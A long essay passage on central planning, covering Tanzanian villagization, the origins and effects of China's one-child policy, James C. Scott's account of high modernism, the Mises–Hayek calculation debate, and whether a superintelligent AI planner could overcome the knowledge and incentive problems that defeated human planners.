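Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, had gentler aims. Most Tanzanians lived on scattered farms, and he argued that the state could not bring schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors to each one. He first asked people to move into villages and later forced them to. Between 1973 and 1976, according to DeLong, his government moved five million farmers and their families. In some districts officials burned houses so that nobody could go back.

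Officials preferred sites beside all-weather roads, where the soil was often poor or unfamiliar. Farmers now lived too far from their fields to guard the crops against pests. Crowding spread cholera among people and disease among cattle, and herds brought to a single place ruined the grazing around it. Agricultural officers had seen the farmers' own methods as disorder. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex, quotes James C. Scott's account of why many African farmers grow several crops in one field. The tall plants shade the low ones and break the wind, the soil is never bare, and a family that has planted early, late and drought-resistant crops is less likely to go hungry.

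Tanzania had to import a great deal of food in the mid-1970s, although drought and the price of oil contributed to its troubles. It escaped famine on the Soviet or Chinese scale, which Scott credits partly to the state's weakness, since peasants could run away, smuggle and drag their feet. School enrolment and literacy rose in the same years, so Nyerere got part of what he wanted.

### China's one-child policy

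In August 1958, early in the Great Leap, Mao told the party's leaders that a population above one billion would be no problem. By the 1970s his government was trying to limit births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, describe its "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which called for late marriage, at least four years between births, and no more than two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those who became pregnant without permission to have abortions. Births per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade.

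Mao's successors wanted faster growth in income per person, and from 1978 they were considering a limit of one child per couple. Song Jian, a missile scientist and expert in cybernetics (the control of machine systems), gave them a scientific argument for it. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh shows how he adapted work by the Club of Rome, which had predicted worldwide shortages, and persuaded the leadership that his solution was "the only way out".

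One possible inspiration for China's one-child policy was a paper in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a desired state. The Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, who co-wrote the paper, asked what birth rate would bring a population to a prescribed mix of ages as quickly as possible, according to Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*. Olsder imagined an island with no migration. He told U-Today that the work was purely mathematical, not a political experiment.

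Dessalles and Chou (2020), in *Population dynamics and control with imposed interbirth refractory periods*, set out the equations behind Song's calculation. Let f(a, t) be the number of women aged a in year t. Then:

∂f/∂t + ∂f/∂a = −μ(a) f(a, t)

f(0, t) = ξ ∫ β(a) f(a, t) da

The first line means that women grow a year older every year and die at a rate μ(a) that depends on their age. The second gives the number of newborn girls, found by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate β(a) for that age, adding up the results, and multiplying by ξ, the proportion of babies who are girls. Adding up β(a) over a lifetime gives the average number of children per woman, which Song treated as the control. If it is one, each generation of women is about half as large as the one before, though the total population still grows for a while when a country has many young women, as China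 did. Song concluded that keeping the population between 700 million and one billion a century later would require one child per woman.

The equations are standard, and their results depend on the birth rates one puts in. Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned of more than 4.2 billion people by 2080, according to an article by the demographer Yi Fuxian in Taipei Times (2023). Reaching that total from one billion in 1980 would take growth of nearly 1.5 per cent a year for a hundred years. That was about China's rate in 1975, when births were already falling steeply. Dessalles and Chou use China's birth and death rates for 1980, a year of low fertility, and get long-run growth of 0.3 per cent a year, which would double a population in just over two centuries. Yi believes that without any restrictions the total would have peaked at about 1.6 billion.

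The choice of target had even less support. Song's group held that the best population for China around 2080 was 700 million or less. Whyte and colleagues call such claims pseudo-science. Greenhalgh (2003) argues in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* that a political judgement about the right size for China's population came to look like a numerical fact. Once the leaders accepted the number, the one-child rule followed by arithmetic.

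Dessalles and Chou point out that the model also ignored how couples would respond, how birth rates would change on their own and how hard the rule would be to enforce. Chinese social scientists had proposed a milder rule, a minimum gap between births with no limit on the number of children. In Dessalles and Chou's version of the model, a gap of about twenty months is enough to make the population shrink eventually, provided couples don't hurry to catch up afterwards. Marketplace (2010), citing Greenhalgh's book on the subject, reports that Song "wowed" officials with computer projections.

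China then enforced the policy through campaigns. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations. Fertility nevertheless rose again after 1980 and fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because the government had stopped insisting on late marriage. Under a later rule, local officials who missed their birth targets could lose a promotion or their post, however well their districts did otherwise. This gave them a reason to underreport births, and parents had their own reasons to conceal children. According to a Hoover Institution analysis, official counts ran low for decades, and at least 13 million people had no legal identity papers by the 2010 census. The policy had thus damaged the population data needed to repeat the calculation on which it was based.

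The Chinese government has said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a study that extended the slow decline in the birth rate from 1950 to 1970 in a straight line and counted the gap between that line and the actual rate as prevented births. In sixteen countries with similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory programme, the average rate fell much faster than that line. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has defended a very large figure, but according to Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017), his projection assumes that without the policy births per woman would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980. Whyte and colleagues credit most of the later decline to economic growth, and note that China's East Asian neighbours reached similarly low fertility with voluntary programmes.

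According to Scientific American, the government decided to allow two children in 2015 and three in 2021. The baby boom it hoped for did not come. Polytechnique Insights reports a projected loss of about 204 million people by 2054 and cites United Nations estimates that the population could fall below one billion by 2070. China is thus moving toward the range that Song recommended, and its leaders now regard this as a problem. Popper expected ends to change during a long reconstruction, and China's changed within the first forty years of a hundred-year plan.

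### Scott's explanation

Scott's model for all such schemes is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there saw a forest mainly as a source of yearly timber income, and foresters began to replace mixed woodland with even rows of spruce or pine. According to DeLong's summary, owners profited for the first century or so, but then the trees did worse because the foresters had cleared away the dead wood and undergrowth that fed the soil. Trees of one kind and age were also more vulnerable to storms and pests.

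A social disaster of this type, in Scott's view, needs four things at once:

- simplified administrative categories, such as registers, maps and standard plots, that let officials survey and manage a society from the centre;
- a faith that science can redesign society, which Scott calls "high modernism" and distinguishes from science itself;
- an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry out the design;
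- a civil society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or colonial rule.

Scott does not think the categories are harmful in themselves, since public health and welfare also depend on them. Even high modernism could lead to useful reform in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. The one-child policy fits all four conditions. The record cards for each woman came from the 1970s campaign, and the faith in redesign came from cybernetics. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010) explains that the experts best placed to object were weak because Mao had wrecked the social sciences while the defence scientists kept working.

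These conditions explain why nobody stops a bad plan. Scott argues separately that the plan is bad because any formal scheme leaves out most of what makes a farm or factory work. When workers follow every rule to the letter, production nearly halts. Scott calls the missing part mētis, a Greek word for the practical skill that comes only from experience. A planner that could acquire such skill would weaken this argument but would not remove the authoritarian state or the prostrate society.

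The philosopher Daniel Little reads Scott as an opponent of authoritarianism rather than of science, and sees a resemblance to Popper (*High modernism and expert knowledge*, Understanding Society, 2010). Little takes from Scott's book the advice to distrust total experiments and to let the people affected by a policy help design it.

### Scott's critics and the digital platforms

DeLong agrees with nearly everything Scott says about planning but complains that most of it comes from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central board could collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. DeLong thinks Scott kept his distance from Hayek because he feared sounding like a free-marketeer. He also objects that Scott never demonstrates his claim that large-scale capitalism flattens local variety much as states do. DeLong argues that people buy tasteless tomatoes because they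 are cheap, and that a firm that ignores its workers' skills loses business to one that doesn't. His argument is fair for competitive markets but applies less to a company with no serious rivals.

Alexander objects that Scott selects his evidence to favour his thesis. Most of the examples concern farming or the resettlement of peasants. Scott also concedes that the old unplanned cities were full of cholera and that scientific farming multiplied harvests, and Alexander finds it hard to see what remains of the case after that. Nor do local people always know best, as the wise Tanzanian farmer does in the story. Some parents refuse vaccines because of a rumour about autism. Alexander also cites Japan's government after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which changed everything at once and succeeded.

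Japan is the hardest of these cases for Popper. Its new rulers abolished the feudal domains and introduced conscription and compulsory schooling within a few years. But they copied armies, schools and banks that already worked in Europe and America, and sent missions abroad to study them. In his reply about machines, Popper says that the designer of a new engine benefits from the mistakes of earlier engineers. Japan's rulers likewise benefited because other countries had already made many of the mistakes. Although the reforms succeeded, they had victims and provoked peasant riots and a samurai rebellion.

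Alexander suspects that speed explains much of the difference. Western farmers took up new methods one at a time and could see how each performed, while Tanzanian farmers got the whole system at once. Little, in another post at Understanding Society, is more impressed and thinks Scott's evidence is so dense that his thesis is close to established fact. The evidence shows in detail how these schemes went wrong, but we can't infer from a collection of failures how often large plans fail.

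The political scientist Henry Farrell applies Scott's argument to software in *High Modernism made our world*, published in Programmable Mutter. A government sees its citizens through statistics and then reshapes the citizens to fit, and Farrell thinks social media companies do something similar when they turn friendships into data and adjust their products to raise a metric. He compares the planners of the 1960s with Facebook, which believed that connecting people was good in itself, and regards the results as a similar kind of failure. He also faults Scott for offering no convincing alternative, since hardly anyone, including peasants, wants to return to a society that runs on peasant knowledge.

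The comparison fits the simplified categories and the faith in redesign better than it fits the other two conditions. Facebook has no police, its users can leave, though their social lives may suffer somewhat, and journalists and legislators attack it freely. That may be why its failures have been much less deadly than those of collective farming, although both began with a measure that left out most of what people cared about. Farrell leaves open whether language models, which are not systems of rules, could capture some of the practical knowledge that bureaucracies miss.

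### Large reforms that worked

Any argument that planning caused these disasters must also consider large plans that succeeded. The effects of planning are also hard to separate from the conditions in which it was tried. The Soviet Union, China and Tanzania were all poor one-party states that had recently come out of war, revolution or colonial rule. The Soviet and Chinese leaders also saw whole classes of people as enemies, and a government that believes this will do harm even without a large plan.

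Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal changed American banking, farming, labour law and old-age support within a few years of 1933. Deposit insurance largely ended the bank runs, and the state pension has lasted. Other parts went badly, such as the National Recovery Administration, which let industries draw up codes for prices and wages until the Supreme Court struck down the law behind it in 1935. Roosevelt had promised "bold, persistent experimentation", but judges imposed some of the corrections against his wishes.

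Clement Attlee's government in Britain (1945–1951) created the National Health Service, extended social insurance to nearly everyone and nationalized coal and the railways. It also started a large scheme to grow groundnuts by machine in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania. The planners misjudged the soil and the rainfall, and the heavy equipment broke down. Newspapers and the opposition in Parliament made the failure a scandal, and in 1951 the government gave up and wrote off about £36 million. So a democratic government could be as ignorant of African farming as Nyerere's officials were, and it lost money and reputation when it was wrong. The Africans who lived on the land had no vote, which suggests that democracy's protection against such mistakes depended on British taxpayers objecting to the cost.

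The campaign against smallpox was the most ambitious of the three, since it aimed to rid the world of a disease permanently. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its effort, smallpox was infecting more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each population. In Nigeria, where vaccine was scarce, health workers tried tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. This worked better, so the programme adopted it. Local officials hid cases to protect their records, so the programme also sent searchers from house to house and paid rewards for finding a case. In parts of South Asia vaccinators used force, which the campaign's success doesn't excuse.

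An admirer of Popper could reasonably call all three programmes piecemeal, provided that the label doesn't depend on the outcome. The New Deal had no blueprint. Attlee's party called its ultimate purpose a socialist commonwealth, but it proceeded by separate laws that a later Parliament could repeal, and the Conservatives soon sold off most of the steel industry. The smallpox programme had a fixed, permanent and worldwide end-state, and was piecemeal only in attacking one definite evil and letting field workers change the method. A plan is therefore not bound to fail just because its aim is large and permanent.

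### What a more intelligent planner would fix

Planners can fail because they don't know enough, because other people have reasons to deceive them, or because nobody can make them stop. All three causes played some part in each of the four cases.

| Case | Ignorance | Incentives to misreport | Unchecked power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet planning | Household wants; local farming conditions | Managers hid capacity and chased the measured quantity | The state took grain from starving villages |
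| Great Leap Forward | Dense sowing; backyard iron | Officials inflated harvests | Mao dismissed the minister who warned him |
| Villagization | Soils, pests and grazing | Less important than in the other cases | Officials moved people by force |
| One-child policy | How far births would fall unaided; how parents would react | Families hid children; officials' careers depended on birth figures | Leaders overrode milder proposals and kept the rule for 35 years |

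Superintelligence would help most with failures caused by ignorance. An AI with a good grasp of plant biology would not have recommended dense sowing, and a better forecaster would have seen that Chinese birth rates were likely to fall as incomes rose. Villagization is the most promising case for such a planner, since much of the harm came from putting people in the wrong places and Nyerere seems to have wanted them to do well. It is harder to say whether any planner could learn everything the farmers knew, and Hayek's argument bears directly on that question.

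Misreporting would become easier to detect but would not go away. In 1959 an honest survey of the fields would have exposed the false harvests, and satellites can now do part of such a survey without relying on officials. But people also change their behavior when they know what the planner measures. Eighteenth-century France taxed houses by their doors and windows, a simple guide to size. According to Slate Star Codex, peasants responded by building with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century. A cleverer tax collector might have foreseen this and chosen a better measure, but people have a reason to manipulate any measure that determines their rewards and punishments. The same would be true of human officials working under an AI, or of other AI systems that it scored on their results.

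Greater intelligence does nothing by itself to limit power, and it may make the abuse of power more efficient. Mao had Peng's letter criticizing the Great Leap Forward. Stalin's officials knew that villages were starving, and better information would have helped them find the grain that peasants had hidden. Alexander mentions a finding in Scott's book that the accuracy of the Dutch population register was one reason so few Dutch Jews survived the German occupation.

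The one-child policy had all of these faults and also a doubtful target. Greenhalgh (2009) writes in *The Chinese biopolitical* that the regime called the limit "the only solution" and imposed it regardless of the social harm. Suppose that in 1980 a superintelligence had been given Song's objective of bringing the population to 700 million by 2080. It would have predicted the evasion, the rebound in births and the hiding of children, and found ways to prevent them. The policy would have come closer to its target, and parents who wanted a second child would have had less chance of keeping one.

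## Whether one planner could know enough

Popper's first premise is that nobody has the factual knowledge needed to rebuild a whole society. In one sentence he goes further and says that we "cannot" have it, because we have too little experience of planning on this scale. In *The Open Society as an Enemy* (2024), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander objects that a lack of experience doesn't justify the word "cannot". People who have never tried something don't know how to do it, but they might learn by trying.

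If the knowledge is obtainable, Popper has shown only that Utopian engineering depends on three conditions that a society may or may not meet. It needs leaders skilled and benevolent enough to win people's consent to the sacrifices, equally good successors who keep to the same plan, and enough knowledge of what people want and need. J. McKenzie Alexander thinks Popper's argument rests mainly on the last condition, because every society has to worry about its leaders.

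He still thinks Popper's suspicion was correct, but his reason is that people have repeatedly tried to get the necessary experience and failed. His main example is Soviet planning. In one of his stories, planners predicted the year's deaths and told funeral directors how many coffins to make. If the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the workers still had to make the other 200. Someone on the spot could have told them to stop, but the planners could not foresee every such case, and they would have taken too long to collect the news and decide where to send the spare timber.

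The Soviet record is evidence about planners who worked with paper forms and telephones. Today an undertaker's orders could reach a central computer within a second. To support the claim that one planner cannot know enough, the Soviet failures must have had a cause that better equipment would not remove. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether such a cause exists.

### The calculation debate

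The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He held that a state that owns all the land, factories and machines cannot use them efficiently, because nobody buys or sells them, so they have no real prices. Suppose engineers can build a dam with a lot of concrete and little labour, or the other way round. They can tell that both dams would hold the water, but to tell which wastes less, they need to express concrete and labour in a common unit. Market prices provide one because rival users bid for both. If the state owns all the concrete, nobody bids for it, so it has no market price to use in the comparison.

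Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, quotes Mises's later claim that "no single man, be he the greatest genius ever born" could rank the endless possible uses of such goods without this help. Mises was describing a limit of human minds, so his claim doesn't settle what a much larger mind could do.

Economists had shown that the right prices for a socialist economy are the solution to a system of simultaneous equations, but Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for each good, then raise it if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus.

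The procedure is easy to follow for a single good. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 100 − 2p tonnes of a metal and producers offer 3p tonnes. The two amounts match at a price of 20. If a board starts at 10, buyers want 80 tonnes and producers offer 30. If the board raises the price by a tenth of the shortage each time, the price goes to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and keeps getting closer to 20, even though the board never learns the two formulas. If it instead adjusts the price by half the shortage or surplus, the price goes to 35, then below zero, and never settles.

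Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) and said that Hayek and Robbins would now be much easier to answer. His reply would be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the age of electronics, and a poor one, because its trial and error takes place in the real economy and causes booms, slumps and sudden losses for particular groups. He admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to keep using the market.

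Some Soviet scientists had similar hopes. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the planned economy, and the CIA set up a taskforce to study the threat. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the network would have cost the equivalent of more than a trillion dollars today, and the Soviet authorities refused to pay for it. In 1971 Chile's socialist government tried a smaller scheme that used telex machines, but the scheme ended with the coup of 1973.

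### Two readings of Hayek

Lange took Hayek's objection to be that planners lacked the computing power to solve so many equations in time. If that is all Hayek meant, his argument weakens as computers improve and would have no force against a superintelligence. The other reading is that the planner lacks the facts to put into the equations, because people can't state them or because the facts don't exist until people choose and trade.

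In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the knowledge needed to plan an economy. That knowledge is spread across millions of people, who each know facts about particular times, places and wants. If we knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, he wrote, only a problem of logic would remain. His examples of dispersed knowledge include a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers and a person who knows of a machine that stands idle half the day. A planning office works from statistics, and statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality or location, although the difference may be what matters for the decision.

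Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. Most do so without knowing about the mine.

Hayek developed the other part of his argument in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown. We hold a race because we don't know who is fastest, and firms compete because nobody knows beforehand which goods people will want or who can make them most cheaply. He adds that people could not just report their skills to a government agency, because much of what they know is an ability to notice opportunities, which they can use only with prices to guide their search.

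Hayek concedes in the same lecture that competition would be wasteful if anyone already had the facts. He also says that a market produces less than we could if someone entered into a computer everything anyone knew or could find out. His case against planning therefore depends on this being impossible.

The argument that one planner could not know enough is weakest today for dispersed facts that people could easily state. A ship can report its empty hold automatically, and a central computer can process every ship's report separately, without lumping them together. The argument is stronger for tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but cannot fully state, and for knowledge that nobody has yet.

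The economist Lynne Kiesling gives an example of the latter, which Davidson quotes. If someone asked you out of the blue what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, you probably wouldn't know. You find out when you have walked five miles along the Chicago lakefront on a hot day and reach a café that sells it for $1.49. A planner couldn't have learned this by asking everyone in advance, because people didn't yet know it themselves.

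### A headquarters and two managers

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of this debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, worked out how that could happen. They imagine a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés, and ask whether headquarters or the managers should own the cafés. Before the business earns anything, all three people put in effort that no contract can specify, such as the months a manager may spend learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. The three later divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which is the amount each person adds on joining the business, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. The two managers can't work together without headquarters.

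People make more effort if they keep more of what it earns, so the best form of ownership is the one that gives them the strongest reasons to work. The answer depends on two numbers:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more an extra unit of effort earns when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. It is at least 1.
- α, the local autonomy parameter, is the share of what a manager's extra effort earns in partnership with headquarters that she could still earn alone with her own café. It lies between 0 and 1.

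Let v be what a manager's extra unit of effort earns when she works with headquarters and one café. Three people can join in six orders. In two of them she comes last, and what she adds is the same whoever owns the cafés. In one order, headquarters is already there and the other manager has yet to join. In the remaining three she comes before headquarters and has only what she owns herself. Leaving out the part that never changes, her reward for the extra effort is:

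if headquarters owns both cafés: λv/6

if each manager owns her café: v/6 + αv/2

The first amount is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could earn a fifth as much alone, so that α = 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination multiplies the return on effort by more than 1.6. If she could earn nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough, because headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés.

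So far in the model, headquarters could use a café without its manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by supposing that a café is useless without local knowledge, and that only its manager can have that knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on board, it can use only one of them, and the multiplier λ disappears from the first line. The comparison is then between v/6 and v/6 + αv/2, so local ownership is better however large the gains from coordination might have been.

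If AI can put the manager's knowledge into a form that headquarters can store and copy, the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is already happening. Machines digitize old records and make them searchable. They learn skills by watching experts, including skills the experts could not have described, and they find patterns in proteins or card payments that no person could have found. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its till records.

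Brynjolfsson and Hitzig deal with computing power separately. Suppose there are N managers and headquarters can keep track of only K of their businesses at a time. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With a hundred cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only ten cafés needs a multiplier above 12. The required multiplier falls to about 2.4 if it can follow fifty, and to about 1.2 if it can follow all hundred. More computing power therefore makes central ownership easier to justify, but only once the cafés can pass their knowledge to headquarters.

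Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may do badly in rare situations that left few records, or with people whose tastes are very unusual, and that signals take time to reach a distant controller. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

### What the model leaves to the market

The early evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each branch when to mix dough, how many staff to call in and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers then decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and that industries that spend heavily on information technology tend to become more concentrated.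 In Anthropic's Project Vend, an early attempt to let a language model run a small shop, the model made some bad decisions and lost money.

Almost all of this growth happened before modern AI, so it shows that cheaper information can help large firms, a narrower claim than the one about transformative AI. It is also weak evidence about planning without markets. Walmart's planners know what a tin of tomatoes costs because suppliers compete to sell to them, and they know what it is worth because customers can shop elsewhere. The model has the same limitation. It starts from the surplus that the business earns, and so assumes that someone can already value the ovens, the premises and the other inputs. Mises thought planners could not do this because nobody would be buying or selling such things.

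The economist Murray Rothbard used this point to explain why a single firm can't take over the whole economy. A firm that makes its own parts can check whether it is wasting money by looking at what other firms charge for similar parts. If it bought up all the other firms, it would have no outside prices to compare with. Davidson, who sets out the argument, adds that General Motors had built elaborate controls to bring local information to the centre, but found in a 1924 downturn that it had no reliable figures for how many of its cars were selling. It had to hire an outside firm to count new registrations.

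In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions the direction of the effect. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while the branches follow a manual. AI that copies this knowledge could let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, so she would no longer need the chain. Online platforms such as Shopify already provide tools for millions of small sellers who make their own decisions. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about socialism.

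Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allowed that knowledge might flow outwards, but thought central control would still win where coordination matters a lot. Neither side has measured λ or α for a real economy, so nobody can say how often coordination matters that much. Goldfarb's objection also concerns what would probably happen if many people had access to powerful AI. It shows only that other people might be able to manage without a central planner, not that a single planner with a superintelligence would lack the knowledge to run things.

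### Skills nobody can state and products nobody has made

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term "tacit knowledge", observed that we know more than we can tell. He thought that studying the theory of the motor car could never replace a driver's skill. He was right, but driverless cars now carry passengers because engineers trained the software on examples of driving instead of writing down the theory. So a machine isn't prevented from learning a skill just because people can't explain it.

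The Cosmos Institute accepts this about driving but says business is different. It describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble. She picks this up from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but couldn't list the signs afterwards. An engineer who wanted to train a machine on such meetings would have to choose what to record, and might include the transcript but leave out the handshake. The manager also lives in the town and will suffer if she misjudges the loan, which sharpens her attention.

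The point about recordings is a fair warning to anyone who builds a planner from existing business data. It is weaker against a superintelligence, which could use far more of the raw sound and video than any engineer would think to label, and could itself talk to the borrower. The essay would need more argument for its further claim that only humans are in direct contact with the world, since a camera is no less direct than an eye. The manager's personal stake matters instead because it gives her a motive to be careful with other people's money, and a planner would need another source for that motive.

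*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement the AI company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, relies on Hayek and Polanyi. It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that more intelligence would not solve this problem. A chef working out a recipe keeps learning from the food and the customers, so a copy of what she knew last month is out of date. The statement contrasts this with chess and mathematics, where machines can improve quickly on their own because the goal is fixed and no facts are hidden.

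This contrast explains why a machine can excel at proofs and still lack the information about which shop has run out of milk. But it shows only that a planner needs access to the facts as well as intelligence. A planner with sensors in every kitchen could update its information as often as the chef does. Thinking Machines sells tools that let customers adapt models to their own work, so it has a commercial interest in the view that knowledge should stay where people use it, although that doesn't make the view wrong.

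The argument about knowledge that doesn't yet exist is harder to answer. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and went ahead despite objections from the rest of the firm. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since they came to want it partly because they could buy it.

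Davidson concludes that AI can't be an entrepreneur because it learns only from records of the past. That argument was doubtful in 2024 and is bad now that machines are proving theorems that appear in no record. Morita also worked from past observations. A superintelligence could have seen the same stereos on the same beach and thought of the Walkman and many other products.

The Cosmos Institute borrows another story, from the economist Israel Kirzner, that supports the case for an AI planner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her crying baby, then sees that it is only a clear container of marbles, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but didn't think of using them. Kirzner concluded that information is useless without alertness. But a much more intelligent planner should notice such things more readily than a tired parent.

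Even so, neither Morita nor a machine could have been sure about the Walkman until people bought it. The example shows that somebody has to try things, and that customers must be free to refuse them. It doesn't show that a private businessman has to do the trying. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that it does, because abolishing the market would abolish entrepreneurs, and no AI or careful planning could recreate them. The best reason for this view is that a market contains many people with different hunches, each of whom can act without persuading the rest. A single planner could also try many ideas, but it would choose them all by the same judgement. If it had shared the other managers' opinion of tape players that don't record, it wouldn't have made the Walkman.

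### People who would rather not tell

People sometimes hide what they know from planners, as Soviet factory managers did with spare capacity. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, the economist Heng-Fu Zou (2025) gives this as one reason for thinking that Hayek's argument still holds despite AI. A comprehensive planner would depend on people to tell the truth, and they would learn to manipulate whatever it measured.

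The café manager has the same problem. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI makes her knowledge transferable, so headquarters can own it. But if she expects to lose her café or her job once the software has learned her customers' tastes, she would be foolish to teach it properly. She might withhold her best ideas or stop developing new ones. The model includes her weaker incentive to learn when she has nothing to fall back on, but it doesn't explain why she would hand over what she already knows.

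Economists can design rules that remove the incentive to lie. If the highest bidder in a sealed auction pays only the second-highest bid, for example, nobody gains by misstating what the object is worth to them. But such rules have limits, however intelligent their designer is. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a single buyer and a single seller who each know only their own valuation. They proved that if it is uncertain which of the two values the object more, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale while keeping the deal voluntary and doing without an outside subsidy. A seller who would accept 40 for a bicycle might ask for 60, while a buyer who would pay 50 offers 35, and the sale fails even though any price between 40 and 50 would benefit both.

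The theorem applies to markets as much as to planners, so it doesn't favour markets. To do better, a planner would have to subsidise each sale, force people to trade, or find out what they really think without asking them, perhaps from their faces, messages and past behaviour. A superintelligence might be very good at the last of these, but it would need constant surveillance, and people who disliked that would have a new reason to hide things. Whether they could still refuse would depend on how much power the planner had over them, which is a separate question from how much it could know.

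### Markets as the planner's instrument

Much of this argument assumes that a planner must replace the market, but a superintelligence that understood Hayek would probably keep the market. Lange described the market and the computer as two instruments that socialist managers could use. The planner could let people own things, trade and start businesses, and read the resulting prices like everyone else. It would then steer the economy through taxes, subsidies and laws. Governments do this on a small scale when they tax carbon emissions. They choose how strongly to discourage emissions, and thousands of firms use their own knowledge to find the cheapest ways to cut them.

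Hayek said that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like prices. It could not recheck every connection between ends and means each time something small changed, so it would have to attach a number to each resource that summed up how much depended on it. A planner could calculate such numbers internally, but Zou insists that simulated prices are not market prices, because nobody has risked any property on them. Real trades would give the planner facts that it could only estimate by simulation.

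This is the best answer to the knowledge objection, and I see nothing in Hayek's argument that would prevent it from working for many purposes.

It leaves open whether such a planner would still be following a blueprint.

In his 1968 lecture, Hayek distinguishes an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, from a market order. The members of a firm all serve one ranking of aims that somebody has chosen. In a market order, people pursue many different aims that nobody has ranked, and no overall result counts as the correct one. On this view, we can tell the two apart by whose aims settle the outcome, but not by the presence of shops and prices.

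China's population target illustrates the difference. Suppose a planner wanted 700 million people by 2080 and, instead of allowing one child per couple, issued a fixed number of birth permits that people could buy and sell. The economist Kenneth Boulding suggested a scheme of this kind in 1964. The permits would go to the couples willing and able to pay the most, and no official would need to ask anyone how much they wanted a child. The planner would use dispersed knowledge very efficiently but still follow a blueprint as rigid as the original, because couples could decide who had children but not the total number.

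A planner that only enforced contracts and kept the air clean, and accepted whatever society resulted, would have no blueprint in Popper's sense. Most proposals would fall between this and a complete blueprint. For example, Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute want AI intermediaries to bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the good they do people, rather than for hours of use or subscriptions sold. In an essay discussing the proposal, the Cosmos Institute objects that each intermediary would have to apply its own definition of what is good for someone. But the intermediaries would compete and people would join by choice, so those who disliked one definition could leave. If a single superintelligence ran the only intermediary, people would have no alternative to switch to, and its definition would become the objective for everyone.

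A planner with a fixed objective would also have a reason to interfere with the market it was learning from. Entrepreneurs search for new products because they expect to keep some of the profit. If the planner taxed away the profit from every product that didn't serve its objective, entrepreneurs would stop developing such products, and the planner would learn less and less about what people wanted beyond what it had already approved. To keep learning, it would have to let some people profit from products that worked against its objective.

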